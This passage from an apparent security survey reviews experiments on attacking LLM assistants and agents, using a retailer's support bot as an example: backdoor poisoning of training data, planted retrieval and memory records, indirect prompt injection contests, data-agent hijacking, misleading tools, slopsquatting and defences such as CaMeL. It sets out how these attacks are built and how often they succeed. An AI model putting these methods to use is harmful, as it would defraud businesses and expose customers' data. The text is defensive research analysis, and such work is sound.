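Even in the last two rows, the size of the loss depends on ordinary permissions. An instruction in a ticket can cost the retailer no more than the assistant can pay out, and a misleading tool can reach only the data and credentials that the agent gives it. In the first two rows, the assistant introduces no new kind of attack but may still increase the damage, because it holds more tokens than the old help-desk program did and a thief who breaks into it can collect them all.

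## Experiments on data: training sets, retrieved documents and memory

A customer can plant an instruction in a ticket just by writing the ticket. Other data reaches the support assistant less directly, through the model's training, the retrieval store or the memory. Researchers call tampering with such data "poisoning", and their experiments measure how much of the data an attacker must control. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. This rate is an estimate of the probability p, which Manadhata and Wing set to 1. Researchers have given less attention to how long the effect lasts.

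### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption larger models would be harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. At the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

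The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each one started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

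A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training on selected examples that turns a model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of poisoned examples worked about as well. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although none of their 161 fine-tuning runs produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

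These results concern behaviour tied to a trigger. The poisoned fraction of the text does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the general loss of quality grows with that fraction.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not determine whether their backdoor would survive the safety training that a real model goes through, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

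In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing when a request contained the trigger, a file path with a certain company's name in it. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent produced the download command for 92.7% of test requests that contained the trigger. It had done so for 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the later stages did not weaken the backdoor. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary tests of ability.

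For the 92.7% figure, a request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure. This is a fair way to count when an attacker gets many chances, but it isn't the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The poisoned 0.1% of the text came to roughly half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%, but that figure comes from a single training run with a less effective trigger, a rare string of characters that averaged only 10.5% even with the full amount of poison.

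So a backdoor can survive clean training, but nobody should quote 250 documents as the price of a harmful agent.

The evidence on model size conflicts. In this experiment success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus, and found that the effect survived fine-tuning better in their smallest model than in their largest. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the smallest model favoured the chosen company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest, at 1.3 billion parameters, favoured it 19 points more often. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

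Fine-tuning may affect the two behaviours differently. Training on ordinary conversations can correct a general preference, but it is less likely to remove a backdoor because those conversations never contain the trigger. Leading models are far larger than any these teams trained, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to them.

### Getting poison past the filters

In all these training experiments the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outsider has to get it there through the open web. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for one common route, a comment on someone else's web page, by multiplying three probabilities:

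P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

A scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, found comments on 3.4%. Standard text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments inserted as a test, and 5.5% of those pages passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates suggests that an inserted comment would survive on about 0.13% of all pages.

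To get 250 poisoned pages into a training set at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if they picked only pages with comments. Graf and colleagues consider such volumes feasible with automated commenting. But they inserted their comments into saved copies of pages, so they didn't test the spam filters and moderators that a real attacker would face, and they used only one developer's filters. Automated advertisements failed as a route because their contents never reached the extracted text.

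The 6,300 comments averaged 37.5 words, while each of the 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 study contained hundreds of random tokens, so the two results together don't show that anyone with a commenting program can plant a backdoor. Some developers also have an AI system rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Plausible false claims are therefore harder to screen out than the harmless backdoor that researchers used to establish the 250-document figure.

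The closest conventional counterpart to a backdoored model is a program that a supplier ships with a hidden function. An engineer who finds that function can delete it and reissue the program, but a model has no corresponding line to delete, so its developer may have to train it again. A retailer that uses the model in an assistant can't make either repair, but it can limit what the assistant may do. Hu, Hu and colleagues likewise recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

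### Planting a document for retrieval

An attacker who can add a page to the retrieval store doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what such a page has to do. It must resemble the user's question closely enough for the software to fetch it, which they call the retrieval condition. It must also lead the model to the attacker's answer, the generation condition. They built each planted text P from two parts, one for each condition:

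P = S ⊕ I

Here ⊕ means joining the parts end to end. When the attackers knew nothing about the search software, they used the expected question itself as S, because no other text would match it more closely. For I, they had a language model write about 30 words stating the false answer as a fact.

The experiment covered three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, with 100 target questions for each. The team planted five texts per question, and the system fetched five passages to answer it. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Texts containing only the question succeeded for at most 6%. Texts containing only the false statement succeeded for 69% on the first collection and 57% on the third, so adding the question helped there. On the second collection, the false statement alone succeeded for every question, because the system fetched nearly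 all the planted texts even without the question in them.

If the retailer's wiki imports resolved tickets, a customer could try this by submitting a ticket that asks how long buyers have to return a kettle and then gives the wrong answer. Because the ticket contains no instructions, a filter that detects instructions would not flag it.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) points out that the set-up favoured the attack, because with five planted texts and five places to fill, the model may receive only the attacker's version. Korn planted a single passage per question and tested 921 questions for which the system could also find the right answer. One kind of passage stated something false. The other followed a method from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025): it opened with the question and dismissed the correct answer as outdated. All the systems ran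 on GPT-5-mini. Three of them answered about 92% of the questions correctly when nobody had tampered with the collection, and their success rates under attack, counting only those questions, were as follows.

| System | Plain false passage | Passage written to be fetched and believed |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches ten passages once and answers | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again before answering | 9.4% | 43.8% |
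| Program that reads and compares whole articles | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The first system retrieved the plain false passage for only about 61.5% of questions and the crafted one for nearly all. That explains part of the gap between the columns, but for most of the systems the passage's wording mattered more than whether it was retrieved. The third system may have done well because it reasoned better, or because it typically had about 2,600 passages to work with, which left the false claim more outnumbered. The attacker also did not try to adapt to any of the systems, as a determined attacker would.

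Other laboratory shortcuts also favour the attacker. Retrieval software usually cuts documents into short chunks before indexing them, which can split a planted text in two, and real users rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that both problems badly weakened earlier attacks, and that rewording alone reduced their success by 40–50%. They then trained a model to write short texts that still work after splitting and rewording. One such text per question succeeded 86–92% of the time across several models, and rewording the question reduced its success by only 7%. This suggests that the older attacks did poorly under realistic conditions mainly because they had not been designed for them.

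It is less clear how much protection a large collection gives. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The original attack, however, succeeded even with millions of documents in the collection.

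In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang and Shu (2026) found that models that reasoned better were more vulnerable to an attack that spreads a false claim over several documents. No single document contains the claim, but the model infers it when it reads them together. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Korn's table might suggest buying a system that reasons more carefully, but these results are a reason for doubt. Comparing sources helps against a document that contradicts the others, but this attack depends on the model combining documents.

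Defences can also look better than they are, because a single success rate averages the attacks they stop with the errors they introduce. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. Existing defences stopped some attacks but also led systems to give the attacker's answer to questions they had not got wrong before.

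In a conventional database, an attacker who wants to change the returns period has to alter the record that holds it, because the program reads only that record. In a retrieval store, the attacker can instead add a page that contradicts the correct one, so the retailer has to control who can add text as well as who can edit existing pages. Cleanup is much the same in both cases. Once someone finds the planted page and removes it from the index, the assistant can no longer retrieve it, which makes this kind of poisoning far easier to undo than a trained backdoor.

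### Why a stored instruction outlasts the session

A model does not learn from a conversation while answering, so an instruction in a ticket normally stops affecting the model when the session ends, unless the agent has saved the instruction in memory.

Suppose a customer writes a ticket that gets the support assistant to save a note that broken-kettle claims need no photograph. A week after the ticket closes, another customer reports a broken kettle, and the software retrieves the note from memory and adds it to the model's input. The note now looks like something the assistant learned from experience. Unless the software recorded its source, neither the model nor an employee can tell that it came from a customer.

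Yang and colleagues distinguish attacks that end with the session from attacks that persist into later sessions, and cite two experiments on persistent attacks. In AgentPoison (2024), Chen and colleagues planted records in an agent's memory or document store. These records had no effect until a later request contained a trigger. The paper reports success rates above 80% on various tasks. The attacker needs a way to write to the store.

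MINJA, by Dong and colleagues (2026), removes this requirement. The attacker uses the agent like any other customer, sending a request that mentions a chosen term, such as a person or product, and includes text that steers the agent into writing a malicious record about it. The agent saves the record itself, and a later request about the same term can retrieve it. The average success rate was 76.8%.

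How far an attack on the support assistant can spread depends on whether customers share a memory. If each customer's notes stay separate, an attacker can poison only the notes that the assistant uses for the attacker's own tickets. That could still win an undeserved refund, but it would not affect other customers. A shared memory is more useful to the retailer because the assistant can apply what it learned from one customer to the next, but this also means that an attacker's poisoned notes can affect other customers' tickets.

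An average success rate doesn't show how long a planted record keeps working. In a busy system, genuine notes about the same product would accumulate and compete with it, as documents do in retrieval, and the software might delete old notes. But the agent might also save new notes based on the planted one, which would prolong its effect. Measuring this would take a test that runs for weeks and includes ordinary customers.

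The conventional counterpart is stored cross-site scripting. An attacker posts a comment containing code, the website saves it, and the code runs in the browser of everyone who later opens the page. Both attacks need only one visit and then reach people the attacker never contacts. Web developers prevent cross-site scripting by converting the characters that mark code into harmless ones before displaying a comment. No such conversion exists for an English sentence, for the same reason that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. The retailer can, however, record the source of every note, keep customers' memories separate and let old notes expire.

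### Data that leaks out

Retrieval can also expose data even when no one has poisoned the data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to insecure direct object reference, a familiar flaw in websites. For example, a customer changes the invoice number in a page's address and sees someone else's invoice, because the site checked that the customer had logged in but not who owned the invoice.

The same thing happens in retrieval if the retailer indexes its files through an account that can read everything and the search ranks passages only by how well they match the question. A customer who asks about a delayed delivery might receive an answer based on another customer's complaint. The customer doesn't need to trick the model, which is working as intended with the passages it received.

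Conventional access control works here, because the software can check each passage against the user's access rights before adding it to the model's input, and the model can't reveal a passage it never receives. Instructing the model to keep certain passages confidential is much weaker, because a user may be able to get it to ignore the instruction.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not measure how often such leaks happen. A laboratory figure would be of limited use, since the experimenter chooses the permissions and could produce almost any rate. Finding out how often organisations leave out the check would require studying real deployments.

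Training data can also leak, because models memorise some passages and may repeat them when prompted in the right way. The retailer would take on this risk if it fine-tuned a model on old tickets. It could not then check access rights passage by passage, because the model's parameters hold no record of which customer each ticket belonged to. If a customer asked the retailer to delete a ticket, it could remove the text from a retrieval store the same day. To be sure of removing it from the model, the retailer would probably have to repeat the fine-tuning without that ticket.

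## Experiments on tools, packages and permissions

Planted text does the most harm when it leads an agent to act, for instance by paying a refund. Prompt injection tests measure how often agents act on such text. Other experiments change which tools, packages or permissions the agent can use and measure the effect.

### How a prompt injection test works

A tester needs a legitimate task, content that an attacker could plausibly control, and an action the user would never want. For the support assistant, the task could be answering a ticket about a late delivery. The tester plants an instruction in the ticket to issue a refund, runs the assistant and checks its record of tool calls for one. The tester also runs the task without the planted text to see whether the assistant can do its job.

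These runs produce two scores, the attack success rate and usefulness (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes). An agent that did nothing would get the best possible score if it were judged on attack success rate alone.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is the best-known test of this kind, and researchers still use it to compare defences. It covers agents that call tools, but not agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. Researchers can add new tasks and attacks, but its built-in attacks are a fixed set that goes out of date as developers improve their models.

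A contest avoids that problem because people keep inventing attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, and a language model judged whether the reply to the user gave the attack away. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to succeed.

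Under the rules, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they also had to hide the attack from the user, and a thief who only wants a refund may not care whether the user notices.

### One attempt, many attempts and an attacker who adapts

Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou similarly reports a 100% success rate and one violation for every 25 chats in an earlier Gray Swan contest. These figures are compatible if the 100% refers to agents that someone eventually beat and the other figure refers to attempts.

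Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, often worked on the others too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 such attacks in their collection, between 44% and 81% succeeded against each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a retailer uses would therefore do best to practise on a strong one.

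Those models date from late 2025. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do better. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). All three report results that the models' developers published, mostly in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests.

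| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87% |

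*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 system card, reports a further improvement with that release. OpenAI's results also show why direct and indirect injection need separate tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, which arrive through the chat itself.

The table doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's, because the companies used different tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares four developers' safety documents and finds that they don't share a benchmark. The 31% in its headline is for an agent running on Opus 4.8 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts around the model, so a buyer has to ask whether a rate describes the model alone or the finished product. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

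A success rate over 15 attempts is also hard to extend to a persistent attacker. If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^(1000/15) ≈ 0.74). If instead 2% of the scenarios had a weakness that attackers find quickly and the rest had none, the rate after 1,000 attempts would still be 2%. The published figure fits both cases. In the 2025 contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, which is closer to the first case, although participants could move between scenarios and reuse what had worked.

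Attack success rates measured in a test hold only if attackers keep using the same kinds of attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. A researcher then designed an attack for that agent and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. By the usual statistical rule, 720 failures in a row suggest a true rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test.

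Developers use adaptive attackers in their own tests. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Adaptive tests provide better evidence than a fixed list of attacks, but their results still depend on how inventive the attacker is.

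### How far an attack spreads

The contest recorded whether an agent took one forbidden action. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also recorded how far the effects went. They studied data agents, which answer questions about a company's databases by writing and running queries and Python code. These included four open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services from Databricks and Google.

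They identified eight vulnerabilities, including three that database engineers have known about for decades. An agent may run a query so expensive that it ties up the database. It may connect through a shared account that can read data the user isn't allowed to see. It may also answer a series of permitted questions that together reveal something secret. For example, a user could ask for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. If North has only one taxpayer, the difference is that person's tax.

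The other five depend more on the model. It has no rule for choosing between conflicting sources, and it doesn't check where data came from. It may repeatedly try to reconcile results from SQL and Python, which can treat the same division differently, or keep adding queries with no stopping point. In a long session, it may also stop following a security policy it followed at the start.

The team derived 14 attack techniques from these, each meant to hijack the agent into unauthorised actions, mislead it into wrong answers, or drain computing resources. They wrote 25 attacks for each technique, 350 in all. They used a five-level scale called blast radius to grade how far hijackings spread. The table gives the results for two of the systems, with 150 hijacking attempts on each.

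| Level | How far the effect reached | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR0 | Nowhere, because the attack failed | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BR1 | One response | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| BR2 | Later turns in the same session | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| BR3 | The isolated environment the agent runs in | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| BR4 | The host computer, the network or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% |

Attackers succeeded more often against DB-GPT than against DataInterpreter, but never got past the container, an isolated environment in which DB-GPT runs code. With DataInterpreter, 9.3% of attempts reached the host or beyond, as did some attacks on the other two open-source systems. In the worst cases, attackers could set up scheduled jobs that kept running their commands. DataInterpreter's higher share of failed attacks doesn't show good security, because it often failed to connect to the database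 and the attack never started. A low attack success rate should therefore be reported with a usefulness score.

Wang and colleagues could not measure blast radius on the commercial services, which don't expose enough of their internal records. Five of the six hijacking techniques never worked against Databricks, and the sixth worked 4% of the time. But documents that contradicted the database misled the service in 80% of attempts, and two techniques for wasting resources worked 76% and 80% of the time. Misleading documents worked slightly more often against Google's service. Success rates for different goals are not directly comparable because each goal had its own threshold. A hijacking attack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, a misleading one if the answer came within 10% of the attacker's figure, and a resource-wasting one if the request cost more than five times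 as much as a normal one.

### Misleading tool descriptions

Most of these attacks work through requests or data the agent handles during a task, but a tool's description can influence the agent earlier, while it is choosing a tool. Yang and colleagues explain that agents often choose by comparing the wording of a request with the descriptions of the available tools. An attacker can publish a tool whose description matches common requests as closely as possible, so that the agent prefers it to the legitimate one.

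This is a separate attack route because the description doesn't need to contain an instruction or even be false. A tool described as "looks up courier delivery status" could do that while also copying every customer address it receives.

The evidence is weaker than for injection. Yang and colleagues cite benchmarks from 2024 in which small changes to descriptions made strong models noticeably worse at choosing the right tool. These results show that the choice is fragile, but not how often deliberate attackers would get their tool chosen over well-known competitors. People also pick software by its description, but an employee usually chooses once and a colleague can review the decision, whereas an agent with an open catalogue may choose again in every task. The retailer can avoid this problem by giving its assistant a fixed list of tools.

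A fixed list doesn't protect against ordinary bugs in the tools or in the software that runs them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks through which an attacker could run code remotely.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. This is dangerous because the main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, let almost anyone upload a package. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the invented names and register harmful packages under them. A developer or agent that later follows the same recommendation will install the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering common misspellings of real package names.

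The first large measurement of invented package names, by Spracklen and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which each appeared in only one model's output.

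Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same kinds of questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same as for the better commercial models two years earlier. The rate for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading models. These rates are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of the paper, mainly because Churilov had previously counted some correct code as errors when the name a Python program used for a package differed from its name in the registry.

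All five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several providers at once, although the registries block some names.

An invented name causes harm only if an attacker registers it and someone installs the package. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and some of the others may have been registered by researchers or by people reserving names defensively. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had already found to be malware and removed. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was so small that it could only have detected a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

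The models in both studies answered without looking anything up. An agent that searched the registry first would presumably invent fewer names. But checking only that a package exists is a poor defence, because a package registered by an attacker would pass. A list of approved packages works against both slopsquatting and typosquatting. It also wouldn't hinder the support assistant, which doesn't need to install software to answer tickets.

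### Showing an agent fewer tools

An agent can also do damage with tools that are perfectly genuine. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested what happens when software hides the tools an agent doesn't need at a given moment. Their agent had a library of 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They counted how many risky tools it could see at each step, then added up the risk of those tools:

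weighted attack surface = Σ risk(t), over the visible tools t

Tools that only read get a risk score of 0, those that make easily reversed changes get 1, and those that take actions such as sending, deleting or paying get 4. With the whole library visible, the agent could see 26 risky tools with a weighted total of 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools (score 4) and three medium-risk ones (score 1). The measure resembles Manadhata and Wing's sum, except that it does not divide by the attacker's effort.

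The researchers compared several ways of choosing which tools to show. The strictest shows a risky tool only if using it is the next step towards the user's goal and something trustworthy, such as the user's confirmation, has authorised it.

| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools per step | Weighted by risk | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 95 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
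| Those it could run at that moment | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| The next step towards the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| The next step, if authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

The second row has about 90% fewer visible risky tools than the first, but the attacker succeeded just as often because the tool they wanted was still among the ten that remained. Reducing the attack surface lowered the success rate only when the filter removed the tools the attacker wanted.

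The percentages don't measure how well models resist attack, because the agent in this experiment was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction it could. If it could see the tool an attack needed, the attack succeeded. Iyer and Babu then repeated the comparison between the last two rows with seven real models and got 25% and 0% for every one. Such identical results from very different models are suspicious. The test set-up forced the models to choose a tool where their interfaces allowed it, and the filter may have left them few tools to choose from. Still, whichever model it uses, an agent cannot call a tool that the surrounding software won't run.

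Hiding tools can block legitimate work. The method has a setting for how strongly it avoids risk when planning a route to the goal. When this was too low, the software planned short routes through risky tools, then hid those tools because nobody had authorised them. Half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed, and overall completion fell to 89%. At the recommended setting, every task succeeded, and the real models processed about 17% more text per task. The result is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks. A company would have to label its own tools and decide what authorises each one, and its mistakes would block work or leave security gaps.

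The protection also disappears if planted text can forge the authorisation. When the researchers allowed that, injection success went back up to 25%. The method also doesn't check how the agent uses a tool once it is legitimately visible. For example, if a customer's ticket about a broken kettle justifies a refund, the refund tool has to be available, and planted text could still change the amount or the recipient.

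### Planning before reading

One way to protect the tools an agent needs is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) clearly explains how the design works.

Suppose an employee asks the system to summarize a customer's ticket and email the summary to the returns team. The first model receives only that request and writes a short program that fetches the ticket, gets a summary and sends it to the team's address. The second model reads the ticket and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the ticket contains an instruction to email customer records to a stranger, it may corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

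Separating the two models stops planted text from determining which actions the software takes, but the text can still corrupt the data those actions use. For example, if the program took the recipient's address from the ticket, the attacker could supply it. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against written policies before each tool call. A policy might forbid emailing customer records to an address that came from a ticket. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, because the software, not the model, keeps track of whose authority is behind each value.

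On AgentDojo, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was far more secure than older defences such as marking untrusted passages, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a harder test, in which attackers planted false data instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence. CaMeL's two-model structure alone reduced that to 25.0%, and adding its normal policies reduced it only to 23.1%, nearly half the undefended rate. A strict mode, which also tracks cases where untrusted data affects a result indirectly, reduced it to 0%. That result depended on precise policies, however, and complete ones are much harder to write for real systems, according to the paper.

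*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the design can't handle tasks in which the untrusted data itself specifies which actions to take, because the plan can't be fixed in advance. "Do whatever this ticket asks" is such a task, and the support assistant's job is close to it. The retailer could write separate plans for refunds, delivery questions and complaints, and have the second model classify each ticket. But the customer's text would then influence the choice of plan. An attacker couldn't add a new action, but might get the refund plan to run when it shouldn't.

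Later designs extend the idea. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the approach to agents that operate a screen, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to groups of agents that exchange messages.

### Likelihood and possible damage

In the data-agent study, Wang and colleagues reran all 350 attacks on DB-GPT with three other models in place of DeepSeek-V3.2. Each of the three halved the average success rate across the 14 techniques, from 36% to between 17% and 18%. Planting database commands, however, worked 24% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 48% with GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model moves risk around without removing it, which is true of individual techniques but understates the drop in the average.

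Attackers still hijacked DB-GPT, but the container kept them off the host computer. The four open-source systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between models. However, the researchers traced the effect to the container in the execution records.

The same difference applies to financial losses. Suppose the retailer's assistant can pay each customer a single refund of up to £500, and the Gray Swan rates apply to it. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, for an average loss of £27.50. Switching to Opus 5 would reduce the average loss to £10, but a successful attacker could still get £500. Keeping Opus 4.8 and lowering the refund limit to £20 would reduce the average loss to £1.10 and the largest to £20, but staff would have to handle every larger refund.

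## Scans of deployed systems: components, servers and credentials

A £20 refund limit protects the retailer only if someone sets it. Researchers examine published components and live servers to find out how often real organisations leave out such precautions. Their numbers depend on where they looked, what they counted as a flaw and whether anyone checked the findings by hand. Several of these researchers work for companies that sell scanners or monitoring and so have a reason to publish large numbers.

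### Model files that run code

Loading a model can run an attacker's code if the model was saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which many developers have used. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to almost any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore publish a model that works normally but also downloads and runs another program when someone loads the file, even if they never query the model. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only the numbers that make up the model and a description of how they are arranged.

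Programmers call this flaw unsafe deserialization, and it affected ordinary software long before language models. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, describes it as one of the two main weaknesses of machine-learning frameworks, the software that developers use to build and load models. It accounted for 38 of the 664 AI vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025 that had a recorded type. This figure counts software flaws and doesn't measure how many malicious files are on model hubs, the sites where developers share models.

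The retailer's provider runs the model, so the retailer would face this risk only if it switched to running a downloaded model itself.

### Risky skills and malicious skills

An attacker can hide something harmful in either the instructions or the code of an agent skill. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), the first large audit of skills, found what the researchers called a vulnerability in more than a quarter of them. The team collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, skills in other languages and skills whose source had disappeared. A program searched these for 14 patterns, such as code that reads passwords or instructions to ignore the user, and a language model then judged the matches in context. The model's verdicts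 varied somewhat between runs, so the team estimated that 23% to 30% of the skills were vulnerable.

Two researchers checked the method by labelling 200 skills by hand. About 87% of the skills the program flagged had a problem by the researchers' definition, and the program flagged about 83% of all the skills that had one.

However, the definition covered malice, carelessness and features that are merely risky. A skill counted as vulnerable if its author let the installer fetch the newest version of a package. The program also flagged two-thirds of the skills for security testing, which have to do things that look dangerous. Even the patterns that "strongly" suggested malice included collecting keys from a computer's settings, which the program could confuse with a legitimate skill's lookup of the key it needs.

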